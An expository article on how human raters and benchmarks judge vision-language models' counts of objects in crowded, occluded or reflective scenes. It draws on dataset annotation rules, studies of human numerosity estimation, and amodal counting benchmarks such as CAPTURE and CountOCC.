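# Scoring approximate counts and quantity claims about crowded or partly hidden scenes

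## When does a picture fail to settle how many things it shows?

A quantity claim is any statement about how many things a picture shows, such as a numeral, a rounded number, a range or a word like "several". Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, make these claims when they caption a photograph or answer a "how many" question. Researchers and developers check the claims using human raters, who compare each statement with the image and record a judgment. Raters can quickly check a claim about three cups on a bare table, but they may be unable to judge one about a crowded or partly hidden scene because they cannot tell what the correct number is.

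Suppose a photograph shows a busy street. Five adults cross the road in plain view, and one of them carries a toddler. The heads of four more people show above the roof of a parked car. Only half of a man is visible at the left edge of the frame. A smudge at the far end must be two or three people. A shop window contains a mannequin and reflects one of the five adults. When asked on different occasions how many people the picture shows, a model answers "five people", "about a dozen people" and "many people".

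"Five people" is correct if the model meant the adults on the crossing, but far too low if it meant everyone in the picture. If toddlers in arms count separately, there are six people on the crossing. "About a dozen" looks fine to a rater who counts 13, but another rater could count 11 or 16 through choices that nobody has written down, and both must then decide how much error "about" allows. "Many people" gives no number to check, and two raters who agree on the count can still disagree about whether it is many.

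### Hidden, blurred and cut off

Objects can hide one another, so a dataset needs a rule for when to count partly hidden ones. FSC-147, a collection of about 6,000 photographs used to test counting of everyday objects, includes a partly hidden object only if less than 90% of it is hidden, according to *Learning To Count Everything* (2021). The counting guidance in *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026), a paper on training such models, sets no percentage and includes partly visible objects wherever context and outline support them. If only a person's hand shows above the roof of a parked car, the person would count under the guidance but probably not under the 90% rule.

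Some photographs in FSC-147 appear more than once, so the dataset also provides an accidental test of how consistently people count such scenes. In *Learning to Count Anything*, Hobley and Prisacariu (2022) found 71 cases where a repeated image had different counts, with gaps of up to 25%. They attribute the gaps to overlapping objects and to partial objects at the edges of the image, and describe these pictures as hard for a person to count accurately. They base this explanation on looking at the examples, without a controlled comparison, but the difference must lie with the annotators because the pictures match.

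Discrepancies are larger when objects are small or blurred. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known image collections using a procedure designed to miss as few objects as possible. Annotators first put a point on anything that might belong to a class. Others drew boxes around the points, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. On 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, the number of labelled objects rose 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. On KITTI, a set of street scenes for driving research, it rose 60%. Most of the added objects were small, hidden or densely packed. By the team's looser standard, COCO's original labels had missed 16,219 objects. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with a probability of 0.8 or more, the original labels had missed 2,685.

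Some of that increase reflects differences in labelling conventions more than missed objects. KITTI's makers had marked some regions to be ignored, but the new annotators labelled them anyway. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) explains that COCO's annotators outlined 10 to 15 objects of a kind individually and then grouped the rest into a single "crowd" segment. Counting COCO's individual outlines in a picture of a packed square therefore gives a minimum. Experts who checked a sample of the relabelled COCO images found that the new labels still missed about 6% of the visible objects.

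A rater may clearly see an object at the edge of the frame and still not know whether to count it. *Learning to Count without Annotations* (2023) shows a picture of burgers for which an automatic counter gave too low a number, possibly because it left out those at the border, and notes that people also find it hard to decide which burgers to count. Sometimes general knowledge supplies a number that the picture lacks. *E3VS-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that look around a three-dimensional scene, excludes a question if its stored answer depends on where the camera stopped. For example, a sofa plainly has four legs, so "1" is an invalid answer even when the photograph shows only one leg.

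### Reflections and pictures of people

The figures in the shop window are sharp and complete, but it can still be unclear whether to count them. Street datasets treat such figures differently. In *CityPersons* (2017), annotators marked posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as regions to ignore. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) puts posters and reflections in a separate class. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people through video, separates out people-like objects whose classification can vary with the viewer or the application, and this group includes real people behind glass. Under that rule, a customer inside the shop would be left out of the count along with the mannequin.

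Annotators do not always follow written rules. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets, describes one in which annotators had applied a label for distant groups of people to reflections in car bodywork, passengers behind bus windows and figures on posters.

*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models count when a picture contains reflections. In one of its photographs, cats appear five times. Two of these appearances are reflections, and one of those shows a cat that is also in direct view, so the room holds four cats. Depending on the question, the correct answer could be five, four, two (the reflections) or one (the cat visible both directly and in reflection). The benchmark has 4,595 such questions, grouped by image and kind of object. The best of 40 models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly in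 13.36% of the groups, while five people averaged 95.98%. Most of these images therefore settle the number once the question specifies what to count.

### What counts as one

Even a clear picture doesn't settle a count if nobody has said what one item is. Even when there is a rule, people can misread it. In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024), the instructions said to count half a coconut as a half, but two of the five annotators counted it as a whole one. Counting pedestrians raises a similar problem. Waymo, the driverless-car company, has its labellers draw one label around a pedestrian holding a small child, but separate boxes for an adult and a child in a stroller, according to the rules reproduced in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025). This suits a car that has to avoid whatever is in the road, but not a headcount on a school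 trip, where a carried child should be counted separately.

Defensible counts differ more when objects form groups. *Counting Beyond Instances* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels 1,330 photographs twice, once for individual objects and once for the bunches, stacks or pairs they form. The average image holds 67 individuals and 8 groups. If a model answers "8" to "how many grapes?" for an image with those counts, it is correct about the bunches but too low by a factor of about eight for individual grapes.

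Two benchmarks test whether models count at the level of detail that the question intends. *Can Current AI Models Count What We Mean, Not What They See?* (Nguyen, Huang and Hoai, 2025) introduces PairTally, a set of 681 photographs, mostly of tabletops, each showing two kinds of object. In about half the pairings the kinds are plainly different; in the rest they are variants, such as black and white peppercorns or shirt buttons with two holes and four. The team asked each system to count one kind, then both together, and checked whether each answer was closer to the true count for one kind or for both. Programs built for counting tended to count everything. CountGD gave too high a number for the requested kind on 83.1% of images, and on 57.3% its answer was closer to the combined total than to the number requested. The vision-language models tended to undercount, and InternVL3 exceeded the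 true count on only 9.1% of images. These were mid-sized open models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The specialist programs' overcounting is more useful to a rater, because it shows that a wrong answer to the question asked can be a fair answer to a broader one.

KubriCount separates the levels more finely. Liu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Count Anything at Any Granularity*, built its 110,507 images from computer-generated scenes, which let them choose exactly how the target objects differ from the distractors. At the first level, all the objects are alike. At the second, targets and distractors differ only in colour or size, at the third in category, and at the fourth in type within a category (sedans against SUVs, for example). The fifth level again contrasts two categories but mixes several types within each, so the counter has to apply a general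 concept. Across all levels, Gemini 3 Flash missed the stored count by an average of 5.41 objects, GPT-5 by 7.81 and Claude 4.5 Opus by 8.87. Newer models have since replaced all three. A counting program that the team trained on the dataset missed by 4.67 on average and did worst on types within a category, where it missed by 8.37. The stored counts come from the software that generated the scenes, so they contain no human miscounts. But an AI image editor then retouched the images for realism, and the team relied on another model to reject any in which the number of objects had changed.

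A matching total can also hide a mistake about what to count. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of ten apples beside three tomatoes. A model that finds seven of the apples and mistakes the three tomatoes for apples reports ten apples and gets a perfect score.

### Four numbers to keep apart

Much confusion about these cases comes from using "the true count" for several quantities. The visible count is the number of objects at least partly visible in the image. The scene count is the number of objects in the photographed scene, including fully hidden ones. In the street photograph, the visible count is 13 or 14, depending on the smudge. The scene count is at least that high, and the photograph sets no upper limit on it, because short people could be standing behind the parked car. Small changes in wording can switch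 a question from one count to the other. For example, *E3VS-Bench* rewrites "how many visible hinges are there on the white door?" without the word "visible". Some researchers ask models to infer what an obstacle conceals, and *Beyond Visible Evidence* (2025) breaks down errors on that task by how much of the target is hidden.

The reference count is the number a dataset stores as the correct answer. It records what some annotators did under some rule, and the repeated photographs in FSC-147 show that one picture can have two different reference counts.

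The admissible range is the set of counts that a careful viewer could defend from the image under a stated counting rule. Changing the rule changes the range, as the street photograph shows:

| Counting rule | Admissible range |
|---|---|
| Every human figure, real or not | 15 or 16 |
| Every real person of whom any part shows | 13 or 14 |
| The same, but an adult holding a small child counts as one | 12 or 13 |
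| Every real person at least 20 pixels tall | 11 |

The last row uses the size limit from EuroCity Persons, on the assumption that the people in the smudge fall below it. This leaves a single number, so a rater can mark a count right or wrong, but the rule leaves out people who are certainly there.

When a rater can't name the number, it may be fixed but hard to find, as with the cats, where zooming in and matching each reflection to its animal gives the answer. Or the image and the question together may allow several numbers, in which case looking more carefully won't help. The rater can't tell whether the smudge is a third person without a sharper photograph, and needs a rule to decide whether the toddler counts.

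Disagreement between raters does not show whether a picture leaves the count unsettled. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), two people who counted objects in the same AI-generated picture gave equal numbers 57% of the time. Dense crowds accounted for much of the disagreement, and so did occasional misreadings of what to count, where one person answered 0 and the other 20.

Benchmark makers mostly try to keep only pictures with a fixed answer. Nguyen and colleagues dropped light green and mint green cups from PairTally because they looked too similar. They also dropped large and small M&Ms, since each size came in several colours and the three example crops that some programs accept could not show whether colour mattered. Wang and colleagues kept only images with clear group boundaries, and Lu and colleagues kept only those whose counts careful inspection can resolve. This is a sensible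 way to measure how often models get a definite count wrong, but it offers almost no guidance on scoring an answer when the picture leaves the number open.

### Where the ratings go

Researchers use human counts as answer keys. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, when two people count a picture differently, a third person's count decides the answer, and the analysis uses only one number. *Visual Thinking* (2026) instructs its counter to note any ambiguity in a separate field, but still asks for a single count. An automatic judge can then apply the key to thousands of answers. The judge in *OneScene-Bench* (2026) is a language model that receives the human-verified count and the answer under test, and must reply with one word, correct or incorrect. It accepts "three" for "3". Its instructions make no allowance for near misses and tell it to reject an answer that gives conflicting counts without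 settling on one, so "13 or 14" would probably fail even where it is the most accurate answer. Other benchmarks accept answers within a set distance of the key.

The same comparison can be used to assign a hallucination label, which marks a statement that the image contradicts or fails to support. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, tests its method on 600 counting questions, half of them about heavily overlapping or cluttered objects. Reference counts are least reliable for such pictures, so a label that treats the reference count as certain may mark a model's answer as a hallucination only because it differs from an annotator's choice.

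Counts also serve as training data. Hobley and Prisacariu trained their counting program using only images and stored totals, with a penalty equal to the absolute difference between answer and total, divided by the total. If a photograph appears twice in such a training set, once with a count of 16 and once with 20, an answer of 20 gets no penalty on one copy and a 25% penalty on the other, and no answer avoids a penalty on both. Developers can also train a vision-language model to increase a reward, a score based on raters' verdicts on its answers. If raters reject every count that differs from the key, the model is rewarded for matching whichever number the annotators happened to store, and it gains nothing by answering "13 or 14".

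## How accurately do people count a crowded image?

Reference counts usually come from people, who reach a number in three ways. When there are only a few objects, such as three cups on a table, people recognise the number immediately without counting, which psychologists call subitizing. When there are more, they either count them one by one or estimate the total. They may also combine methods, for example by counting the people at the front of a crowd and estimating the rest.

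### Recognising, counting and estimating

In 1871, Jevons tested his own estimates by tossing black beans into a dish and quickly judging how many there were. According to *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources* (Burr, Turi and Anobile, 2010), he never made a mistake with up to four beans. He made errors with more beans, and the spread of his estimates grew in proportion to the number in the dish.

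In 1949, Kaufman, Lord and Reese studied the "direct reporting of number", in which someone looks at a collection too briefly to count it and answers with a numeral. They introduced the word "subitizing" for the fast, accurate and confident judgments people make about small sets. According to Portley and Durgin's summary in *The second number-estimation elbow* (2019), people answered very quickly for the smallest sets, but response times rose steeply above four items and levelled off somewhere between six and ten.

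The large ratios between small numbers (two is double one, whereas 12 is only slightly more than 11) don't seem to fully explain why small sets are easy to count. In *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?*, Revkin, Piazza and colleagues (2008) asked 18 people to name briefly shown numbers of dots. One task used 1 to 8 dots, and the other used 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. The ratio between 10 and 20 is the same as between one and two, so if only ratios mattered, 10 to 40 should have been as easy as one to four. People made almost no mistakes from one to four, but they often made them even at 20 and 30. Overall, they were wrong on 21% of trials in the first task and 51% in the second, although each task had only eight possible answers.

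Subitizing still takes attention. In *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008) gave people a simultaneous second task, and accuracy on small sets fell severely as that task became more demanding. They argue that one mechanism handles both small and large sets, contrary to Revkin and colleagues. Burr and colleagues propose that estimation works for sets of every size and that attention adds precision for the smallest. On any of these accounts, a rater who is also checking colours, actions and place names in a long caption could miscount three or four objects.

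For larger sets, only counting gives an exact answer, and it is slow. Revkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each item beyond the first three or four added 200 to 400 milliseconds. At that pace, counting 50 people would take 10 to 20 seconds and counting 200 would take 40 to 80, if the viewer never lost their place.

### The spread of estimates

Estimates follow Weber's law, so their spread grows in proportion to the number of objects. The Weber fraction is *w* = *s*/*n*, where *n* is the true number of objects and *s* is the standard deviation of a person's sense of that number from one look to the next. Piazza and Izard (2009), in *How Humans Count*, report the same pattern in infants, in adults from different cultures and in several animal species. Two models predict this pattern equally well. In one, the mind represents numbers on an evenly spaced scale and the noise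 grows with the number. In the other, the noise is constant but the scale is logarithmic, so larger numbers lie closer together.

Revkin and colleagues measured the Weber fraction by asking the same 18 people which of two groups of dots was larger, and found an average of 0.18. When people had to name the number of dots, their answers varied more, with a standard deviation of 23% of the average answer. Naming adds a step to the judgment, and the dots in that task also disappeared quickly. Applying both figures to three sizes of crowd gives these spreads:

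| True number | Standard deviation at 18% | Standard deviation at 23% | Range of about two-thirds of answers at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 8 to 12 |
| 50 | 9 | 11.5 | 39 to 61 |
| 200 | 36 | 46 | 154 to 246 |

The last column assumes that the answers centre on the true number and follow a normal curve. Even then, a person who glanced at 50 objects would say exactly 50 only about 3.5% of the time, and give a number between 45 and 55 a little more than a third of the time. A rater who only glances at the picture therefore has no good grounds for rejecting a claim of 45 or 55.

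People are better at comparing two groups than at estimating the size of one. Adults can tell apart numbers in a ratio of 7 to 8, such as 70 and 80, according to *Adaptation biases the parallel perception of subitized numerosities*. But a rater checking "80 people" has only one crowd and must estimate its size, which introduces more error.

### Why large crowds seem smaller

People tend to guess too low when they estimate how many things are in a crowded image. In Portley and Durgin's first experiment, 40 students saw patterns of dots for 0.4 seconds each and typed how many they thought there were. Half saw patterns of 1 to 224 dots, and the other half saw only patterns of more than 25. In the first group, average estimates were close to the true number up to about 20 dots and then fell further and further short.

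Above 20 dots, the estimates followed a power function, estimate = *a* × *n*<sup>*b*</sup>. If the exponent *b* were 1, doubling the dots would double the estimate. The exponent was 0.70 for students who saw only large numbers, so doubling the dots raised their estimates by about 62%. It was 0.50 for students who saw the full range, so doubling the dots raised theirs by about 41%. Estimates of the same number also varied, by 23% in the first group and 26% in the second.

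Krueger (1972), in *Perceived numerosity*, found exponents between 0.72 and 0.78 when people estimated numbers of dots or Xs, and reported a "striking tendency" to underestimate. When people were given a number and had to produce that many Xs, the exponent rose to 0.94. A rater checking a model's claim also starts with a number and judges whether the picture fits it, so the estimation experiments may overstate how much a rater will underestimate.

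The arrangement of the objects also affects estimates. Krueger's dots looked fewer when bunched together than when spread out. Chesney and Gelman (*Visual nesting impacts approximate number system estimation*, 2012) found that estimates were lower when more of the items sat inside one another. Durgin, Aubry and colleagues (2022) suggest that people avoid bias up to about 20 dots by mentally dividing them into a few clumps, each small enough to recognise at once, and that this strategy fails with larger sets. These experiments used simple shapes on plain backgrounds. In a photograph of a packed square, people bunch together and hide one another, so glance estimates are probably at least as low.

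People also see fewer items in a group after looking at a large number of items, and more after looking at a small number. In *Adaptation acts directly on the sensory representation of numerosity*, Benedetto, Anobile and colleagues (2026) found that both dense and sparse dot patterns distorted later estimates, though sparse patterns had a smaller effect. A photograph of 40 people might therefore look emptier to a rater who has just viewed a series of stadium pictures. The experiments used controlled dot displays, so the size of the effect in a series of real photographs is uncertain.

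### Showing people a correct example

People can correct much of their bias if they see a group of known size first. Revkin and colleagues showed participants 16 labelled examples at the start of each block and gave the right answer after every mistake. Average answers then came close to the true numbers, even for 80 dots. The 23% spread in the table above comes from these calibrated participants, so their individual answers were still unreliable.

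A mislabelled example also shifts people's estimates. Yeo, Wilkey and Price (2019), in *Malleability of mappings between Arabic numerals and approximate quantities*, describe an experiment that Izard and Dehaene published in 2008. Some participants saw 25 dots labelled "30", and others saw 39 dots with the same label. The first example raised estimates and the second lowered them, across the whole tested range of 9 to 100 dots. In a later session, each person saw a different example. Those who had started with 25 dots lowered their estimates after seeing a larger group, but those who had started with 39 did not raise theirs. If a project trains its raters with a photograph whose stated count is too low, showing them a correct example later may not bring their estimates back up.

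A suggestion alone can have the same effect. In a 2013 experiment by Sullivan and Barner, which Yeo and colleagues also describe, people heard that the largest set would contain 75, 375 or 750 dots, when it contained 350. Most people's estimates moved towards the stated maximum, though estimates for sets of 8 and 12 moved less than those for sets of 20 or more. This is a problem for anyone checking a model's output, because the rater usually reads the model's number before judging the picture. A rater who has just read "about 60 people" may well give a higher estimate than one who has read "about 30". The experiment did not test this directly, but a project could guard against it by asking raters for their own count before showing them the claim.

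People also differ in how much they respond. Among the 71 students Yeo and colleagues tested, those who were less consistent before receiving a false maximum tended to shift their estimates more. The same example may therefore bring one rater close to the truth and barely change another's answers.

### Counting without a time limit

Annotators can usually look at a photograph for as long as they like, which should remove most of the error from glancing. The best figures come from Penguin Watch, where volunteers mark penguins in photographs taken by automatic cameras in the Antarctic region. About ten volunteers mark each photograph that contains animals. A program then groups nearby clicks and counts an adult if the group has at least four clicks, or a chick or egg if it has at least two.

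Jones, Arteta and colleagues (2020), in *Processing citizen science- and machine-annotated time-lapse imagery for biologically meaningful metrics*, compared these combined counts with those of one expert on 1,183 photographs from four sites:

| Site | Average penguins per photograph | Average gap between volunteers and expert | Photographs with a gap of at most one | Volunteers lower | Volunteers higher |
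|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damoy Point | 11.8 | 1.36 | 70% | 113 of 300 | 102 of 300 |
| Half Moon Island | 15.0 | 1.20 | 72% | 116 of 283 | 58 of 283 |
| Port Lockroy | 11.0 | 1.23 | 72% | 92 of 300 | 61 of 300 |
| Petermann Island | 36.4 | 3.70 | 36% | 170 of 300 | 85 of 300 |

The average gap was between 8% and 12% of the average number of penguins at every site. This was much smaller than the spread of glance estimates, but the gap in number of penguins was largest where there were most birds. If the expert's count served as the reference, a margin of one penguin would accept about 70% of the volunteers' counts at the three less crowded sites and only 36% at Petermann Island. Four sites are too few to establish a general rule, and the expert may have made mistakes too.

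At Petermann Island, the volunteers' count was too low twice as often as it was too high, partly because adults often hide chicks. With chicks left out, the average gap fell to 2.36, but undercounts were still twice as common as overcounts. The website also let volunteers move on after marking 30 animals, fewer than the average photograph from the island contains, which partly explains the low counts.

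Crowd-counting datasets typically store a dot for each head. *Towards Using Count-level Weak Supervision for Crowd Counting* (2020) notes that annotators commonly put a dot on each object as they count it, so the positions are a by-product of counting. *Cross-head Supervision for Crowd Counting with Noisy Annotations* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that dots are often missing or misplaced, and attributes this to heavy overlap and the differing sizes of near and distant heads.

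A missing dot makes the total one too low, while a misplaced dot leaves it unchanged but can cause errors in a program trained to locate people. In 2020, Wan and Chan modelled each recorded position as the true position plus a random error, with the same typical error for every head. *Scale-Aware Crowd Count Network with Annotation Error Correction* (2023) criticises that assumption because near and distant heads differ in size. A ten-pixel error may leave a dot on the right face in the foreground but move it to another person in the back row. Position errors, whether or not they vary with head size, do not account for people the annotator missed.

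Published datasets can contain large mistakes. *ZIP* (2025), which introduces a crowd-counting program, gives three examples from NWPU-Crowd, a large collection of high-resolution crowd photographs. In one, annotators marked reflections in a glass building as heads and counted 439 people, while the program counted 272. In another, they mistook a natural texture in the background for a dense crowd and counted 993, while the program counted 448. In the third, they marked too few of the people on a screen. These examples show that reference counts can be wrong by hundreds, but not how often this happens. The program's own counts may also be wrong.

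Frequent labelling problems can make a benchmark hard to interpret. In *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025) tested models on FSCD-LVIS, a set of photographs of many kinds of object. The best model matched the reference count on only 4% of these images, but was right on 80% of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. When the team inspected the photographs, they found many questionable reference counts, with objects cut off by the frame, objects that barely stood out and categories that nobody could sensibly count. They conclude that the errors stem more from the dataset than from the models. The comparison can't fully separate the two causes, because the generated shapes hardly overlapped and were much easier to count.

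Marking every object also becomes slower and less reliable as a scene gets denser, and Owusu and Sheshappanavar report that some datasets therefore use a single total. If people estimated that total, it is probably biased downward, like the estimates in the dot experiments.

### Averaging several people

When people's errors are independent, averaging their answers divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of people. If individual estimates of 50 objects have a standard deviation of 11.5, the average of nine estimates has a standard deviation of about 3.8.

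Averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share. Portley and Durgin describe a 1982 experiment by Krueger in which 800 people each made a single estimate, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Estimates still grew only in proportion to the number of dots raised to the power 0.85, and Krueger calculated that they would be accurate at about 20 dots. For 200 dots, these figures imply an average estimate of about 142, which is 58 too low. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 23%, or 33 dots, about two-thirds of nine-person averages would fall between 131 and 153. With 100 people, about two-thirds of the averages would fall between 139 and 145, a narrower range that is still well below 200.

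The median has the same weakness, because if most people guess too low, the middle answer is too low as well. But one person's extreme answers hardly change the median, though they can badly distort the average of a small group. Portley and Durgin had to exclude one such student, some of whose estimates were 20 standard deviations above the average of the others.

Calibration and averaging correct different errors, so they work best together. A project could show raters several photographs with carefully checked counts, then take the median of their independent answers for each new photograph. Weighting raters by their past accuracy is often impractical. In Seal Watch, where volunteers mark seals, one animal can have up to 94 marks, but most volunteers are anonymous and contribute very few marks. *Fine-Grained Counting with Crowd-Sourced Supervision* (2022) explains that this rules out methods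 that model each person's reliability.

Combining volunteers' marks by vote can worsen an undercount. Suppose each volunteer has a 30% chance of noticing a partly hidden penguin. Out of ten volunteers, at least four will mark it only about 35% of the time, so a rule requiring four marks will usually miss the bird. Requiring two marks would keep it about 85% of the time, but would also count more rocks that two people mistook for penguins. Jones and colleagues required four marks for adults and two for chicks because these limits generally matched the expert most closely. They also required two for eggs, which they believe volunteers often miss.

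Averaging also misleads when people have followed different rules. If one rater counts 13 real people in the street photograph and another counts 16 by including the mannequin, the reflection and a third person in the smudge, their average is 14.5. That number isn't correct under either rule, and it hides why the raters disagreed.

### Marking, zooming and tiling

Putting a dot on each object helps people avoid counting it twice and lets a second person see what the first one counted. It takes longer than estimating at a glance, and tired annotators may stop early or become careless. Marking also can't help with objects that the annotator misses or that nobody could see, a distinction that matters in wildlife surveys.

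Hou and colleagues tried a similar method on models, telling them to draw a box around each object and label it before giving a total. This clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the generated shapes, but not GPT-5. Only Gemini improved on everyday photographs from FSC-147, and none of the three did on FSCD-LVIS. A list of boxes makes a model's count easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is more accurate.

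Zooming in helps with small objects but removes some of the surroundings that people use to recognise them. Jones and colleagues note that a person can identify a penguin from its beak alone, which is easier when the rest of the colony is in view. If a background texture resembles a crowd, an annotator may also need to look at the whole scene to realise that it contains no people. Switching between close and wide views avoids both problems but takes more time.

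Dividing an image into tiles makes each count smaller. Suppose a photograph shows 200 birds and a rater divides it into ten tiles of about 20 birds each. Even if the rater only estimates, average estimates are roughly accurate for numbers that small. With a spread of 23%, the standard deviation is 4.6 birds per tile. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 15 birds, compared with 46 for a single unbiased estimate of the whole picture. The real gain would be smaller, because a rater who guesses low on one tile will tend to guess low on the others.

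Raters can also count birds twice at the edges of tiles. If ten of the 200 birds lie across a border and the rater counts them in both tiles, the total is ten too high. The rater therefore needs a rule, such as counting each bird only in the tile that contains its head. Overlapping photographs need more preparation. In *Counting animals in aerial images with a density map estimation model*, researchers used pairs of aerial photographs to model the height of the ground and corrected the distortion from the terrain. They then joined the images and cut them into tiles 448 pixels square, so that each penguin appeared only once in the dataset.

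## Should objects that cannot be seen be counted?

Marking, zooming and tiling help people find objects that are at least partly visible in a photograph, but not objects completely hidden behind something else. "How many are there?" can mean the visible count or the scene count, which also includes fully hidden objects. A rater has to know which count is meant before checking the number.

### Two ways to read the same question

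Someone who asks how many people are in a photograph usually means how many are visible, and does not expect the answer to allow for a child who may be hidden behind a sofa.

Suppose a photograph of a crate shows a full top layer of 24 cans, and six cans of a second layer are visible through the slats at the front. The visible count is 30. But a shopkeeper asking how many cans there are wants to know how many there are to sell, so the natural answer is 48, which is two full layers.

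Whether to count cars hidden behind a lorry depends on the purpose of the count. If five cars are visible and a lorry blocks the view of part of the road, "five cars" is a good caption. Someone using the same picture to estimate the length of a ferry queue would also want to count the cars behind the lorry.

If a model and a rater interpret the question differently, they will disagree even if neither miscounts. If the model includes hidden cans and answers 48, but the reference count includes only the 30 visible ones, the answer looks 60% too high, and with the interpretations swapped it looks 37.5% too low. The rater also can't tell from "48" alone whether the model inferred the hidden cans or counted some cans twice. If the model adds "two layers of 24", the rater can see that the hidden cans were included and check the reasoning.

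### Counting behind a box

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can infer hidden objects when the picture gives good evidence for them. Researchers call this amodal counting, after "amodal completion", which means inferring the covered parts of a partly hidden object. The team used pictures of objects in a regular pattern, such as rows of cups, and placed a black box over some of them, so the visible pattern was the evidence for what was hidden. In a typical version of the instructions, the model had to assume that the pattern continued behind the box and give the total as if the box were not there, which made it clear that hidden objects should be counted.

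The benchmark has two parts. The first has 924 photographs from FSC-147, showing 92 kinds of object. OpenAI's GPT-4o selected photographs with a clear pattern, then people checked them and placed each box so that enough of the pattern stayed visible. The average photograph contains 61 objects, 14 of them behind the box. The second part has 1,250 computer-generated images of 5 to 15 dots or squares arranged in rectangles, circles or triangles, with about three of them hidden on average. Every image exists with and without the box.

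The error on each image is the difference between the answer and the reference count, divided by their sum:

error = 100 × |*y* − *ŷ*| / (*y* + *ŷ*)

Here *y* is the reference count and *ŷ* is the model's answer. The benchmark reports the average over all images. In one example, GPT-4o treated a partly covered tray of 20 bread rolls as a four-by-four grid and answered 16, an error of 4/36, or 11%. An answer of 24 would have had an error of 4/44, or 9%, so the measure penalizes overcounts slightly less than undercounts of the same size. A model that never gives a final number gets the maximum error of 100%.

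| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Generated images, no box | Generated images, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |

Three undergraduates who had never seen the task also tried 100 boxed images from each part. Their average error was 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the generated images, while the four models averaged 26.8% and 15.0% on the same images. The models are long out of date, but the human result is still useful to a rater because it shows that people can infer a hidden count quite accurately when the objects follow a pattern.

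Even so, an error of 3.8% on a photograph of 61 objects means missing the total by four or five. Some of that error may come from the answer key, which for the photographs is the number of objects in the original picture. If an egg tray has an empty space behind the box, a person who follows the instructions perfectly will overcount by one.

A model can get a low error on this test without inferring any hidden objects. If a photograph has 61 objects and 14 are hidden, a model that correctly counts only the 47 visible ones has an error of 13%, which is lower than GPT-4o's average. CountGD, a specialist counting program that tended to count everything in PairTally, behaves much like this model. On 149 photographs that it had not trained on, its error rose from 3.2% without the box to 10.3% with it, which was still lower than the error of all four vision-language models.

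To separate poor counting from poor inference, Pothiraj and colleagues gave some models a written list of object positions along with the boxed photograph. GPT-4o's error fell from 14.8% to 9.2% when the list covered only the visible objects, and to 2.9% when it also covered the hidden ones. GPT-4o therefore had trouble both counting the visible objects and inferring the hidden ones.

The team also asked the four models to count only the hidden objects, and their average error rose from 27% to 58%. Part of that increase occurs because the same mistake produces a larger percentage error when the count is smaller. A model that finds two of four hidden objects has an error of 33%, but missing two objects in a total of 20 produces an error of only 5%.

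The models also favoured certain answers. On the generated images, GPT-4o answered 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, all of which are common groupings or fit neatly into a grid. InternVL2 and Qwen2VL answered 5 and 10 too often. When a model gives one of its favoured numbers for a partly hidden group, the answer may therefore reflect this bias more than the image.

Qwen2VL's confidence was also an unreliable guide to whether its counts were right. The team measured confidence in two ways: by asking the model for it directly, and by generating 20 answers to each question and finding what share agreed. Confidence was generally lower where errors were larger, but the model sometimes gave badly wrong counts with high confidence, particularly when a box covered part of the image. Owusu and Sheshappanavar cite another study, JUS, that found vision-language models consistently overestimate how certain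 their counts are. A rater shouldn't accept a hidden count merely because the model reports high confidence or repeats the same number.

### Training a counter to infer hidden objects

Objects in most scenes are arranged less regularly than bread rolls on a tray. *Beyond Visible Evidence* introduces CountOCC, a version of CountGD that is designed to count hidden objects without relying on a regular pattern. It also introduces two test sets, FSC-147-OCC and CARPK-OCC, based on FSC-147 and on CARPK, a collection of drone photographs of car parks. The team placed black rectangles over the pictures to cover roughly 25% to 35% of the objects and kept the original counts as the answers.

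CountGD converts an image into numerical features that describe each region, then looks for regions that match the requested object. Where a box covers part of the image, the features describe the box. CountOCC first uses several general-purpose vision programs to estimate where something blocks the view. It then replaces the features in those regions with a prediction based on the visible surroundings and the requested object, and counts as CountGD does.

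The team trained the program by giving one copy an original photograph and another copy the same photograph with a box covering part of it. The second copy learned to reproduce the features that the first had extracted from the covered region. The team also trained both copies to rely on the same parts of the image.

The table gives the average number of objects by which each program missed the reference count. The middle column is for a version of CountGD that was trained on boxed photographs but had none of the new components.

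| Test set | CountGD | CountGD trained with boxes | CountOCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC-147-OCC | 14.42 | 13.39 | 11.49 |
| CARPK-OCC | 9.28 | 6.29 | 4.87 |
| CAPTURE photographs | 14.97 | 11.37 | 10.70 |
| KINS street scenes | 31.77 | 14.31 | 10.73 |
| FSC-147 without boxes | 5.74 | not reported | 7.02 |

CountOCC had the lowest error on every test with hidden objects, although most of its gain on the CAPTURE photographs came from training with boxes. On FSC-147-OCC, its average error for the hidden objects alone was 5.80, against 18.16 for CountGD. But learning to infer hidden objects made it less accurate than CountGD on photographs with nothing covered.

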